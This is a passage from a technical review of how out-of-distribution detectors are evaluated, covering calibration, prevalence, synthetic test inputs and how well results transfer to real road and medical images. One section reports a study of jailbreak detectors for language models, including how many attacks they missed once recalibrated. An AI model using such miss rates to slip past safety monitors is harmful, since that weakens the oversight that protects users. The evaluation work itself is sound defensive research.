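Neither calculation gives the detection rate, which depends on the anomalies. Umsonst and colleagues note that developers often can't predict these. Even for known defects, the detection rate can vary widely. Deng tested one detector on three random splits of the normal images, with a target of at most 10% false alarms. The AUROC averaged 0.974 and varied by only about 0.006, but the share of small defects caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

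Because the guarantee has 95% confidence, it also allows the false alarm rate to exceed its target in up to one calibration in twenty. On another dataset, one of Deng's splits produced 12.3% false alarms against the same 10% target.

### When normal inputs change

The guarantee holds only while normal inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Suppose a developer has reached the 0.0095% false alarm rate, so that half of the alarms are true. In winter, one normal input in a thousand starts to show snow, which the detector always flags. The false alarm rate then rises to about 0.11%, and precision falls from 50% to 8%.

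Zhang and colleagues conclude that image detectors are likely to make this kind of error by flagging blurred and restyled images as OOD. In their full-spectrum ImageNet test, which counts such images as ID, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods was more than 10% lower than in the standard test.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model break its rules. They set the thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, one detector's false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On a second set of real prompts, the false alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Setting the thresholds with an equally small set of real prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the small sample doesn't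 explain the high rates.

Recalibrating on real prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then missed more attacks. For one detector on Llama 2, the average detection rate over twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. It caught only 11.4% of the attacks of one kind, even though its AUROC on them was 0.942. When Tehabsim and colleagues let the false alarm rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, the detector caught all of these attacks.

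Deng recommends considering recalibration after a change to the detector, camera, lighting, material or production process, or when the scores of normal inputs shift. A rise in alarms could mean that normal inputs have changed or that OOD events have become more common, and someone has to look at the flagged inputs to find out which.

### What to report when prevalence is uncertain

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false alarm rate on realistic inputs, and the detection rate for each kind of attack at a strict limit such as 1% false alarms. The same figures would be useful for OOD detectors, with a miss rate for each kind of OOD input. But if one input in 10,000 is OOD, fewer than 1% of alarms are correct at a 1% false alarm rate. Developers should therefore set the limit based on how common they expect OOD inputs to be and how many alarms people can handle.

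A report should also give precision at several stated prevalences, with intervals. Abbasi and colleagues suggest prevalences from 1% to 10% for hijacked agents, but rarer events need lower values. Intervals matter even when a test records no false alarms. One of their detectors, which used word frequencies, flagged none of the 825 harmless AgentDrift sessions, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Its precision would then be at least 77% at 2% prevalence, but could be as low as about 2% at a prevalence of one in 10,000. The result may not apply to other data, because the synthetic sessions contained telltale wording.

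The prevalence is often little more than a guess. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions, and *HALLMARK* notes that studies of faulty citations count affected papers, but the calculation needs the share of citations that are faulty. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of prevalences. A tester who doesn't know the prevalence can still report $d/f$, which is 19 for a detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms. An alarm from that detector multiplies the odds that an input is OOD by 19, but the final odds still depend on the prevalence.

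Once the system is running, people can measure its precision by checking its alarms, but this doesn't reveal the prevalence or the miss rate. Suppose they confirm 20 true alarms among a million inputs. There may have been 21 OOD inputs, of which the detector caught 95%, or 200, of which it caught 10%. To tell these cases apart, someone has to review inputs that the detector accepted. Even if the detector missed 180, a random sample of 1,000 accepted inputs would have an 84% chance of containing none of them.

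## How altered and synthetic test inputs are made

Real OOD inputs are hard to find in operation, so testers usually make their own. They can withhold real examples from training, alter ordinary ones, or create new ones with a drawing program, a simulator or a generative model. All these methods can supply inputs far faster than operation does, but a person or program still has to determine whether the results are OOD.

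### Withholding real classes

The method closest to real data is to train the classifier on a labelled dataset with one or more classes left out, then use real, unaltered examples of those classes as OOD inputs. An input is labelled OOD if its class was left out of training. Because all the examples come from one collection, the detector can't succeed merely by relying on differences in camera or image style.

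Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used BeaverTails, a set of answers to prompts in which people have sorted the answers by type of harm. They trained a classifier to recognise one type, non-violent unethical behaviour, and used four other types, in two pairs, as the out-of-distribution inputs. Maximum softmax probability missed 90% of the texts in one pair and 93% in the other. A comparison model trained on real examples of the withheld types still missed 22% and 51%. Some of the detector's misses may therefore be due to the categories being similar, since even training on them directly did not fully separate them.

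The choice of withheld classes largely determines how hard the test is. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) therefore sorts unseen classes into eleven levels of difficulty. On the nine easiest, more accurate classifiers tended to be better at detection, with rank correlations between 0.6 and 0.73, but accuracy was no longer a useful predictor on the two hardest. Wrong labels may have affected these results, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found in-distribution content in 38.2% of the images they checked from this benchmark.

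Withholding a class also changes the system being tested. Developers normally deploy a classifier trained on every class, so the test evaluates a method of building detectors rather than the finished detector. Repeating the test with each class withheld in turn helps, but CIFAR-10 provides only ten kinds of novelty this way, far fewer than the 59 needed to show that the average miss rate across kinds is at most 5%.

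### Corrupting images at graded strengths

To make an augmented test input, the tester applies a known operation to a real ID image, such as blurring it or lowering its contrast. The altered copy keeps its original class label, and the tester decides how strong the alteration must be for the copy to count as OOD. Testing at several strengths gives a curve of results instead of a single one.

Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoPatch*, measured such curves for nine detectors, using 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They counted every altered ImageNet image as OOD, even at the mildest strength. These are the AUROCs for lowered contrast with two of the detectors, NNGuide on a ResNet-50 and RankFeat on a larger network:

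| Strength | NNGuide | RankFeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.619 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.873 |
| 4 | 0.933 | 0.928 |
| 5 | 0.992 | 0.974 |
| All five together | 0.767 | 0.891 |

NNGuide barely beats chance on the mildest change and is almost perfect on the strongest. If the tester gave all these images one OOD label, the result would be 0.767, which hides that difference. The ranking also depends on the strength of the change, with RankFeat leading by 29 percentage points at strength 1 and NNGuide slightly ahead at strengths 4 and 5.

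NNGuide's low AUROC at strength 1 may not be a fault if the classifier still labels those images correctly. The tester can check this by plotting the classifier's accuracy on the same axis. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) measured accuracy in this way for four models that locate objects in photographs, and found that it fell steadily as the corruption became stronger. For a system that only needs to stop wrong answers, detection should improve roughly where accuracy drops. Readers who disagree about how much blur makes an image OOD can choose their own cut-offs from the same two curves.

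A curve can also show that a detector responds in the wrong direction. In one set of results in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), AUROC fell from 0.42 to 0.04 as Gaussian blur on CIFAR-10 images increased. At the strongest setting, the detector almost always rated a blurred image as more normal than an ordinary one. Caetano and colleagues' detector, which learned to tell real patches of images from reconstructed and generated ones, showed a smaller decline. Its AUROC averaged 0.972 over all corruptions, but on JPEG-compressed images it fell from 0.836 to 0.781 as the compression became stronger.

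Different corruptions can differ in difficulty even at the same strength setting. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that finds people in aerial search-and-rescue images, includes smoke and dust hazes that leave the images with almost the same contrast. At the strongest setting, one model found 39% of the people through one haze and 6% through the other. An average score across corruptions therefore depends on which corruptions the tester included and how they set the strength scales.

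The same approach works for new classes if someone can grade how new they are. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts images into levels by how much they differ from the training data in meaning and, separately, in appearance. It then measures how much a detector's performance changes from one level to the next.

### Drawing plain images as unit tests

Programmers use the term "unit test" for a small check with an obvious right answer. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 unit tests for ImageNet detectors, to go with the natural photographs in NINCO. For each test, a program generates 400 simple images without using any real photographs. Some sets contain black, white or grey images, which clearly show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the images.

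Many detectors that did well on photographs failed. The table shows the percentage of images missed by detectors on two networks, both of which had extra training on ImageNet-21K:

| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey | Single colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 |
| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
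| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt | Maximum softmax probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ConvNeXt detector using Mahalanobis distance detected nearly all the single-colour images but none of the black ones, although its average miss rate on NINCO was among the lower ones. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and its variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. These failures could matter in practice because a covered or broken camera may produce this kind of image.

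Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, because an average can hide them. Suppose a detector misses 27.5% of images on average across NINCO's 64 classes. If the tester added black images as a 65th class and the detector missed all of them, the average would rise only to 28.6%.

### Simulating scenes and faults

With a simulator, the tester specifies details of a scene, such as the weather and the position of each vehicle, and the program calculates what the sensors would record. The tester therefore knows the conditions exactly and can compare them with the written limits of the operational design domain to decide which images are OOD. The runway study described earlier did this with the aircraft's position and angles, so nobody had to judge by eye whether an image showed a normal approach.

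Simulators can also reproduce faults that develop over time. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a trained program lands a spacecraft. The benchmark has nine ways to introduce a fault, and it does so in one of two ways:

- For faults in what the program observes, it records a normal landing and alters the record afterwards. This leaves an exact normal copy for comparison.
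- For faults in the controls or in how the spacecraft moves, it introduces the fault during the landing, because the program's response affects everything that follows.

The first approach is less realistic if the landing program uses the same faulty readings as the detector. In a real spacecraft, the program would fly differently in response to a wrong altitude, but the altered record still contains the actions it took when the readings were right.

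The tester decides what the fault is and when it starts, so the benchmark can also measure how long a detector takes to detect it. The benchmark compares scores after the fault with scores from the same point in normal landings, because the end of a normal landing looks different from its beginning. Several detectors were good at detecting altered observations, but delayed observations remained difficult to detect.

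### Generating images at the edge of the known classes

Unlike a simulator, an image generator can produce unfamiliar images without someone describing each scene. Two methods, Dream-OOD and BOOD, do this by choosing unusual points in a feature space and turning them into images. Researchers built both mainly to train detectors, which they then tested on real images.

Dream-OOD comes from *Dream the Impossible* (2023) and is also a chapter of a thesis by Du (2025), *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*. It works in three steps:

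1. Train a network so that its features for each image lie close to a numerical representation of the image's class name. The features of cat photographs then gather around the representation of "cat".
2. Sample points from parts of this feature space where the training data have low likelihood.
3. Give each point to a diffusion model, a program that normally makes pictures from written prompts. In a prompt such as "a picture of a cat", the sampled point replaces the representation of "cat".

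Low likelihood decides what counts as OOD here. However, an unlikely point may still lie well inside the region that the classifier assigns to one class. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, wanted images closer to the boundaries between classes, where they expected training to help a detector most. Their method uses the same kind of feature space and starts with the features $z$ of a real image of class $y$. It repeatedly changes them by

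$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is its loss, which is larger when the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability. Each step moves every feature by $\alpha = 0.015$ in the direction that increases the loss. The number of steps until the predicted class changes shows roughly how close the image was to a boundary. BOOD keeps the 5% of images that needed the fewest steps, moves their features across the boundary and two steps further, and has a diffusion model turn the results into pictures.

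Liao and colleagues generated 100,000 images and used them as outliers in training. When CIFAR-100 was the ID data, the average miss rate on five real OOD datasets was 10.7% with BOOD and 40.3% with Dream-OOD. The gain was much smaller on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where the miss rate was 35.4% with BOOD and 38.8% with Dream-OOD.

These numbers measure how useful the images are for training, not whether each image is correctly labelled OOD. BOOD labels features as OOD when the classifier's prediction changes, but a change from "cat" to "dog" may only mean that the features have moved into another known class. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that too many extra steps can cause this, and that the classifier's boundary can be wrong. They also tried generating pictures from the features closest to the boundary without moving them across it. A detector trained on those pictures missed 99.6%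 of OOD inputs, probably because it had learned to treat pictures of known classes as OOD. Using such pictures to evaluate a detector would contaminate the test set.

### Writing OOD text with a language model

Abbas and colleagues also generated outliers for training, but in text. They used Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, and divided the task by how far the text should be from the ID data:

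- For near-OOD text, they put ID examples in the prompt and asked for text from the same general area but a different class.
- For far-OOD text, such as maths problems, they first had the model write a few examples. They then put those examples in a second prompt to get more varied text.

They removed invalid, repetitive and very long or short results, and trained a smaller language model to recognise the rest as OOD. On real maths problems and computer programs, this detector missed nothing. With online comments as the ID data, it missed 10% of film reviews and 13% of a collection of statements about social groups. On the two pairs of withheld harm types from BeaverTails, it missed 56% and 66%.

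With this method, the person who writes the prompt decides what is OOD. Abbas and colleagues generated separate text for each kind of outlier they planned to test, so they had already chosen maths problems as a category before the detector scored perfectly on them. There was some transfer, as a detector trained on generated maths problems and statements about social groups also caught every real computer program, but a developer still can't write a prompt for a kind of input that nobody has thought of.

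### Searching for outliers that a detector accepts

The methods so far make inputs without looking at how the tested detector responds. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, instead use the detector's own scores to look for its worst mistakes. Their method, Evaluation-via-Generation, starts with an OOD dataset, such as photographs of house numbers, and a generator $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. One generator rotates, shifts, resizes and slants a given photograph, and another changes its colours. A third is StyleGAN2, an image-generating network trained on the OOD dataset. Let $f$ be the detector's score, where higher means more abnormal. The search then runs as follows:

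1. Choose a starting $z$ and calculate the score $f(g(z))$ of its image.
2. Make a small random change to $z$ and score the new image.
3. Keep the change if the new score is lower, meaning that the detector finds the image more normal. If the score is higher by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
4. Repeat this for 2,000 steps and save the image with the lowest score.
5. Run 5,000 such searches, and calculate the AUROC of the saved images against ordinary ID images.

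The third step lets a search leave a point where every small change raises the score, so it can find a more serious failure elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues set $T$ to 1 and measured scores in standard deviations, so a change that raises the score by one standard deviation has a 37% chance of being kept. If the search ran long enough, it would visit each $z$ with probability proportional to $e^{-f(g(z))/T}$, and so spend most of its time on the outliers that the detector accepts most confidently.

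The detectors had CIFAR-10 as their ID data. On the original house numbers, eleven of the fourteen had an AUROC above 0.93, and several were too close to perfect to rank. The search separated them:

| Detector | Original images | Worst rotated, shifted or resized images | Worst StyleGAN2 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.893 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.620 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.488 |
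| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.169 |

SNGP is designed to be less certain far from its training data, but the search found a generated house number that it scored as more normal than any of 10,000 real CIFAR-10 images. CSI held up best on house numbers, possibly because its training included similar rotations and colour changes. But when the outliers were faces, its AUROC fell from 0.890 on the original images to 0.484 on the worst generated ones.

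The saved images also showed what kind of mistake each detector makes. Mahalanobis distance tended to accept pink and cyan images. Three detectors trained to withstand tiny changes to individual pixels were still easy to fool with rotations and shifts. Images that fooled one detector often fooled others of similar design, but outlier exposure and CSI could each recognise the images that fooled the other most.

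**Using disagreement to choose the images.** Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also generate difficult images, but without using the detector under test. They train an image generator to make pictures that look like the training data but don't belong to any known class. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_p\, (\text{visual distance}) - \lambda_s\, (\text{disagreement})$$

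The first term rewards images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The second keeps them visually close to the training images. The third rewards images on which a group of classifiers disagree, where disagreement is

$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ contains the class probabilities from classifier $t$, $T$ is now the number of classifiers, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one classifier is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, their average prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 0.69 using natural logarithms. Each separate prediction has zero entropy, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both classifiers give 50/50, their average also has an entropy of 0.69, but so does each separate prediction, so the disagreement is zero.

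Mukhoti and colleagues keep only images on which the classifiers' disagreement is within a chosen range, 0.4 to 0.8 for ImageNet, so what counts as OOD depends on the classifiers. These images often contain pieces of a known object in a strange order, so a person can't recognise it. They are harder to detect than the images in ImageNet-O, an existing test set. The best of four vision transformers had an AUROC of 0.914 on ImageNet-O and 0.847 on the generated images, using the entropy of its predictions as the score.

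Classifiers can also disagree about an unusual but genuine picture of a known class. The range for disagreement reduces this risk, but it also excludes any new object on which all the classifiers confidently agree. Such agreement would be a serious failure, and Evaluation-via-Generation could find it if the generator could produce such an object.

The later methods Dream-OOD and BOOD use more capable image generators, but they use them to train detectors rather than to search for their failures. Some newer test collections include synthetic outliers as a regular category. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* has a synthetic set called Syn-IS, and *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images, has a synthetic category alongside its near and far ones. Adding noise to the ICONIC-444 test images generally made detection worse, but a detector based on nearest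 neighbours became better at spotting the synthetic outliers at the two highest noise levels.

### Finding a weakness or estimating a miss rate

A single generated house number that a detector confidently accepts shows that the detector has a weakness. To estimate a miss rate, the tester also has to know how often each kind of input appears in the test, because the rate is an average over inputs.

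To see how different the two results can be, suppose a detector misses one in every 1,000 images from a generator. If a tester draws 2,000 images at random, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%$$

If the tester repeats this many times and saves the most normal-looking image from each batch, the detector will have missed about 86% of the saved images, even though its overall miss rate is only 0.1%. Evaluation-via-Generation deliberately searches for failures, so it could widen this gap further. SNGP's AUROC of 0.488 therefore describes its worst cases, and it may still be able to detect an average generated house number.

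The methods also differ in what an ordinary miss rate on their inputs would describe:

| Method | What decides that an input is OOD | What the miss rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld classes | The class list | The withheld classes, in the proportions tested |
| Corruptions | The strength the tester chooses | The chosen mix of corruptions and strengths |
| Unit tests | The absence of any known object | One simple kind of image at a time |
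| Simulation | Written limits or an introduced fault | Scenes at the frequencies set in the simulator |
| Dream-OOD and BOOD | Low likelihood or a changed prediction | Images from that generator |
| Generated text | The prompt | Text from that prompt and language model |
| Evaluation-via-Generation | The dataset behind the generator | Only the worst images found |
| *Raising the Bar* | Disagreement among classifiers | Generated images within the chosen range |

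A detector may still have weaknesses even if a search finds none. The search is guaranteed to reach the worst image only if it runs for enough steps, and nobody knows whether 2,000 is enough. The generator may also be unable to produce the image that would fool the detector.

A tester can still use the same generator to estimate how often the detector catches its images, by choosing each $z$ at random without looking at the detector's scores. If the detector catches all 299 images chosen this way, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of the generator's images. This doesn't show that it would catch 99% of real house numbers.

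## Whether results on synthetic inputs hold for real ones

A detector that catches every generated image of a house number may still miss real ones. To find out how well results on synthetic inputs hold for real ones, researchers test the same detectors on both. They can then check whether the synthetic test gives roughly the same miss rate as the real one, ranks the detectors in the same order, and exposes weaknesses that also occur with real inputs.

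A synthetic test can be useful for one purpose even if it fails at another. Suppose two detectors miss 10% and 20% of the synthetic inputs, but 30% and 40% of the real ones. The synthetic test ranks them correctly but greatly understates both miss rates. Another test might understate the miss rates and also rank the detectors incorrectly, yet reveal that one of them accepts black images from a broken camera.

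Much of the evidence comes from driving. A segmentation model labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The detector also scores every pixel, to find those that belong to an unfamiliar object, such as a dog or a lost crate.

### Generated street scenes

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) compared 40 segmentation models on generated and real images. All were trained only on Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs from European cities.

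The first experiment tested accuracy under covariate shift. Loiseau and colleagues trained an addition to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to draw a street from a map of labelled pixels. They gave it maps from Cityscapes with prompts for night, rain, snow, fog or India. Because the generator follows the map, the tester already has a label for every pixel in the generated image.

They then correlated the models' accuracy on these images with their accuracy on real photographs of the same conditions. The correlation was 0.85 for night, 0.86 for rain, 0.85 for snow, 0.77 for fog and 0.71 for India. For night, this was more than twice the correlation with accuracy on ordinary Cityscapes images. A larger generator raised the correlations for fog and India to 0.89 and 0.93. Images with simple artificial fog had a correlation of 0.70, lower than the 0.78 for unaltered images.

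The second experiment tested OOD detection by adding 42 kinds of object to Cityscapes images:

1. Choose a random square in the image.
2. Have Stable Diffusion draw the object there, using the surrounding pixels as context.
3. Paste the result back, then add some noise and let the generator remove it, which hides the join.
4. Use another model to find the object's outline, which becomes the OOD label.

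This produced 23,040 images, from which people picked 656 that looked realistic. Loiseau and colleagues compared results on these synthetic images with results on 100 real photographs of unusual objects. They scored each pixel by the entropy of the model's prediction or by its largest logit. The correlation between synthetic and real results was around 0.8 on several measures, including AUROC, with the 656 selected images, and somewhat weaker with all the synthetic images.

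If the two sets of results followed a joint Gaussian distribution, a correlation of 0.8 would put two random models in the same order on both tests about 80% of the time. That is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but less useful for choosing between two similar ones. A correlation also doesn't show whether the miss rates are right, since doubling every miss rate would leave it unchanged. And because this experiment compared networks that used the same score, it doesn't show that generated images would correctly rank different scores, such as entropy and Mahalanobis distance.

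Loiseau and colleagues also used the images to train a detector. On real photographs, its false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 11.8% to 8.1% with the selected images and to 8.2% with all of them. They conclude that testing needs more realistic images than training does. This is plausible, because a detector can still learn from crude images to give unfamiliar things higher scores, whereas a test has to be about as difficult as the real task. But the full set is also much larger, so its size may have made up for its lower quality.

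### Pasted objects and real road hazards

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) tested detectors on pasted and real objects. For the pasted set, they cut objects such as cats, sofas and aeroplanes out of other photographs and placed them in Cityscapes scenes. For the real set, they relabelled photographs from another team, which had placed hazards on roads and recorded them with the same camera setup as Cityscapes.

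Their main measure was average precision, which summarises precision over all detection rates. The table also shows the false alarm rate at 95% detection, for four of the eleven methods:

| Method | Average precision, pasted | Average precision, real | False alarms, pasted | False alarms, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density, lowest score across layers | 62.1% | 4.3% | 17.4% | 47.2% |
| Feature density, weighted across layers | 57.2% | 4.7% | 13.4% | 24.4% |
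| Extra "other" class | 45.0% | 10.3% | 19.4% | 22.1% |
| Dirichlet network, trained to be uncertain about unknown pixels | 31.3% | 34.3% | 84.6% | 47.4% |

The best method on pasted objects had an average precision of only 4.3% on real ones. Some of this drop occurs because real hazards cover a smaller share of the pixels, which lowers the average precision of even random scores from 2.5% on the pasted set to 0.3% on the real one. But the false alarm rate, which doesn't depend on that share, also rose sharply. The real photographs also have smaller objects and show more car parks and industrial areas, so pasting can't account for the whole gap.

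The ranking also changed, but how much depends on the measure. The Dirichlet network rose from seventh to first by average precision, yet it had the highest false alarm rate on both sets. Across the methods, the correlation between pasted and real results was 0.09 for average precision and 0.59 for false alarms.

Newer detectors do much better. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, report average precision on Fishyscapes' hidden test images, including these four detectors:

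| Detector | Pasted objects | Real hazards |
|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 92.4% | 44.2% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 95.2% | 46.0% |
| RPL with CoroCL | 96.0% | 55.4% |
| RPL with DiffEEL, Xia and colleagues' method | 96.5% | 71.4% |

The pasted test ranks these four detectors correctly. Of the 28 pairs among all eight detectors compared, 25 have the same order on both sets. But the pasted scores are now so close to the maximum that they don't show how much the detectors differ on real hazards. They also still overstate performance. The best detector's false alarm rate at 95% detection was 0.34% on pasted objects and 1.28% on real ones.

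On Fishyscapes' public validation images, the gap between results on pasted and real objects has almost closed. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average precision of 95.3% on pasted objects and 93.1% on real ones. But this set has only 30 pasted and 100 real images, and developers can see the labels. Mask2Anomaly scored 69.4% on the public real images and 46.0% on the hidden ones, so OoDDINO's score on real objects may also drop on the hidden test.

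### Real test sets also differ from one another

A real test set can be a poor guide to other real inputs. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that the real images in Fishyscapes have little variety, with seven kinds of object and 12 scenes in the validation data. They built two sets of real photographs with 26 and 31 kinds of object, but say that even these don't come close to covering every possible anomaly.

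Loiseau and colleagues used one of those sets, RoadAnomaly21, for their comparison. Chan and colleagues tested ten methods on it and on the real Fishyscapes validation images. SynBoost, which looks for differences between a photograph and a reconstruction of it, had an average precision of 64.9% on Fishyscapes and 56.4% on RoadAnomaly21. A method trained to give uncertain answers on outliers scored 44.3% on Fishyscapes and 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21. Across all ten methods, the correlation between scores on the two real sets was 0.57. So when results on a synthetic test disagree with those on one real set, the use of synthetic images may not be the cause.

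Weather makes a large difference too. Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called ComsAmy from 468 real photographs with 48 kinds of anomaly. Of these, 250 were taken in clear weather and 218 in bad weather or at night. From the first group to the second, the average precision of a detector called RPL fell from 65.4% to 49.7%, and its false alarm rate at 95% detection rose from 43.6% to 61.4%. The two groups show different scenes and objects, so weather may not explain the whole difference. Xia and colleagues' improved version of RPL still had a false alarm rate of 38.8% on the full benchmark, about 30 times its rate on the real Fishyscapes hazards.

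### Artificial artefacts and unusual brain scans

In one medical imaging study, the synthetic test was harder than the real one. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) tested detectors for a model that finds multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, in *Improving Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Image Segmentation*. For the synthetic test, they applied eight kinds of artefact, such as noise, blurring from movement and missing slices, to 50 ordinary scans. For the real test, they used six groups of unusual scans: two of the wrong type of scan, one showing tumours, one with the skull still included, and two from other multiple sclerosis datasets.

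Each detector had two versions, one on a network that marked only lesions and one on a network that also marked regions of the brain. The table gives average AUROCs, calculated from Lambert and colleagues' results, for six of the eight combinations:

| Detector | Network marks | Artificial artefacts | Unusual real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Lesions | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Maximum softmax probability | Lesions and regions | 0.84 | 0.99 |
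| Disagreement among five networks | Lesions | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Disagreement among five networks | Lesions and regions | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Distance between features | Lesions | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Distance between features | Lesions and regions | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The same three of the eight combinations did worst on artificial and real scans, but the artificial scans were less reliable for choosing among the good ones. The distance detector on the lesion-only network, for example, came second on artificial scans and fifth on real ones.

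The artefacts also revealed a weakness that the real scans did not. With the network that marked brain regions, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on every group of real scans, but 0.15 on scans with missing top and bottom slices. It therefore usually rated an incomplete scan as more normal than a complete one. This may be because the method averages uncertainty over the whole scan, and the network is confident that the empty slices contain nothing.

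Lambert and colleagues included this artefact to imitate a file-transfer error, so the failure matters if such errors happen in practice. The artefact had little effect on the lesion model itself. The overlap between predicted and true lesions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.68 to 0.63.

### Traces of pasting and rendering

A detector may succeed on synthetic inputs by responding to traces of how they were made. A dog pasted into a street photo can have sharper edges, different lighting or less noise than the rest of the photo. If the detector relies on those differences, it will do worse on a photo of a real dog in the street.

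Blum and colleagues found signs of this in a third part of Fishyscapes, which uses objects from the web. Between March and June 2019 they improved the pasting by adding effects such as motion blur. The average precision of the feature-density method that had scored highest on pasted objects fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, and that of a nearest-neighbour method fell from 50.4% to 36.5%, while several methods of other kinds improved. The objects also changed, but the pattern suggests that the feature-based methods relied partly on flaws in the earlier pasting.

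Testers can check for this by pasting in familiar objects as a control. Suppose a detector flags 5% of real cars, 60% of pasted cars and 90% of pasted dogs. Much of its success with the dogs is probably due to the pasting. Loiseau and colleagues ran such a control by having their generator draw cars into street scenes. The models reacted to these cars much as they did to real ones, and very differently from how they reacted to generated unfamiliar objects. This is good evidence that the drawing process didn't have a strong effect, but it isn't conclusive, because the generator may draw cars more convincingly than arcade machines or bathtubs.

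Using public photographs as backgrounds creates another shortcut. A program could compare each test image with the original Cityscapes photograph and flag whatever had changed. Blum and colleagues added artificial fog to some of the backgrounds to prevent this.

### Shared assumptions and shared generators

A generator can also favour detectors that are based on the same assumptions. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, fit a statistical model to ordinary data and change the model to produce outliers. One such model, a vine copula, describes how the variables depend on one another. They acknowledge that a detector based on a vine copula could have an unfair advantage on data from this generator, and suggest leaving such detectors out of the comparison.

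Leaving them out avoids the bias but leaves them untested. Another check is to use several generators with different assumptions and see whether the ranking holds. It did not in Steinbuss and Böhm's tests. The five-neighbour version of Local Outlier Factor, which compares each point with its neighbours, came last when the outliers were spread evenly over the whole space, but first when they lay near clusters of ordinary points or broke the usual dependencies between variables. The best methods on the real data were much the same as with evenly spread outliers, so using only one of the other generators would have favoured the wrong method.

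The problem is more direct when training and test outliers come from nearly the same process. According to Xia and colleagues, most leading road detectors learn from objects cut out of other datasets and pasted into Cityscapes. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still uses training outliers made from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Fishyscapes' pasted test also puts cut-out objects into Cityscapes scenes, and COCO includes all twelve kinds of object used in that test.

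*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes the dominance of outlier-trained detectors on the pasted set to the set's "synthetic nature". This explanation favours the paper's own method, which needs no outlier training. But outlier-trained detectors also do well on real photographs, so they learn more than how to recognise pasting.

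To measure the bias, a tester can train the same detector with and without pasted outliers and compare the improvement on pasted and real test sets. If training with pasted outliers cuts the miss rate by 40 percentage points on pasted objects but only 5 on real ones, most of the gain on pasted objects probably depends on the training and test outliers being made the same way. The tester can also make the test outliers with a generator whose outputs no detector has trained on.

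Xia and colleagues changed the training outliers instead. They replaced more than half of the cut-out objects with generated ones and blended all the objects more carefully into the scenes, keeping the total at 44,500. RPL's average precision on the public real Fishyscapes images rose from 66.7% to 71.0%. RPL may have learned misleading cues from the crudely pasted objects, but the generated objects were also more varied, which could also explain the gain.

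### Objects that nobody thought to include

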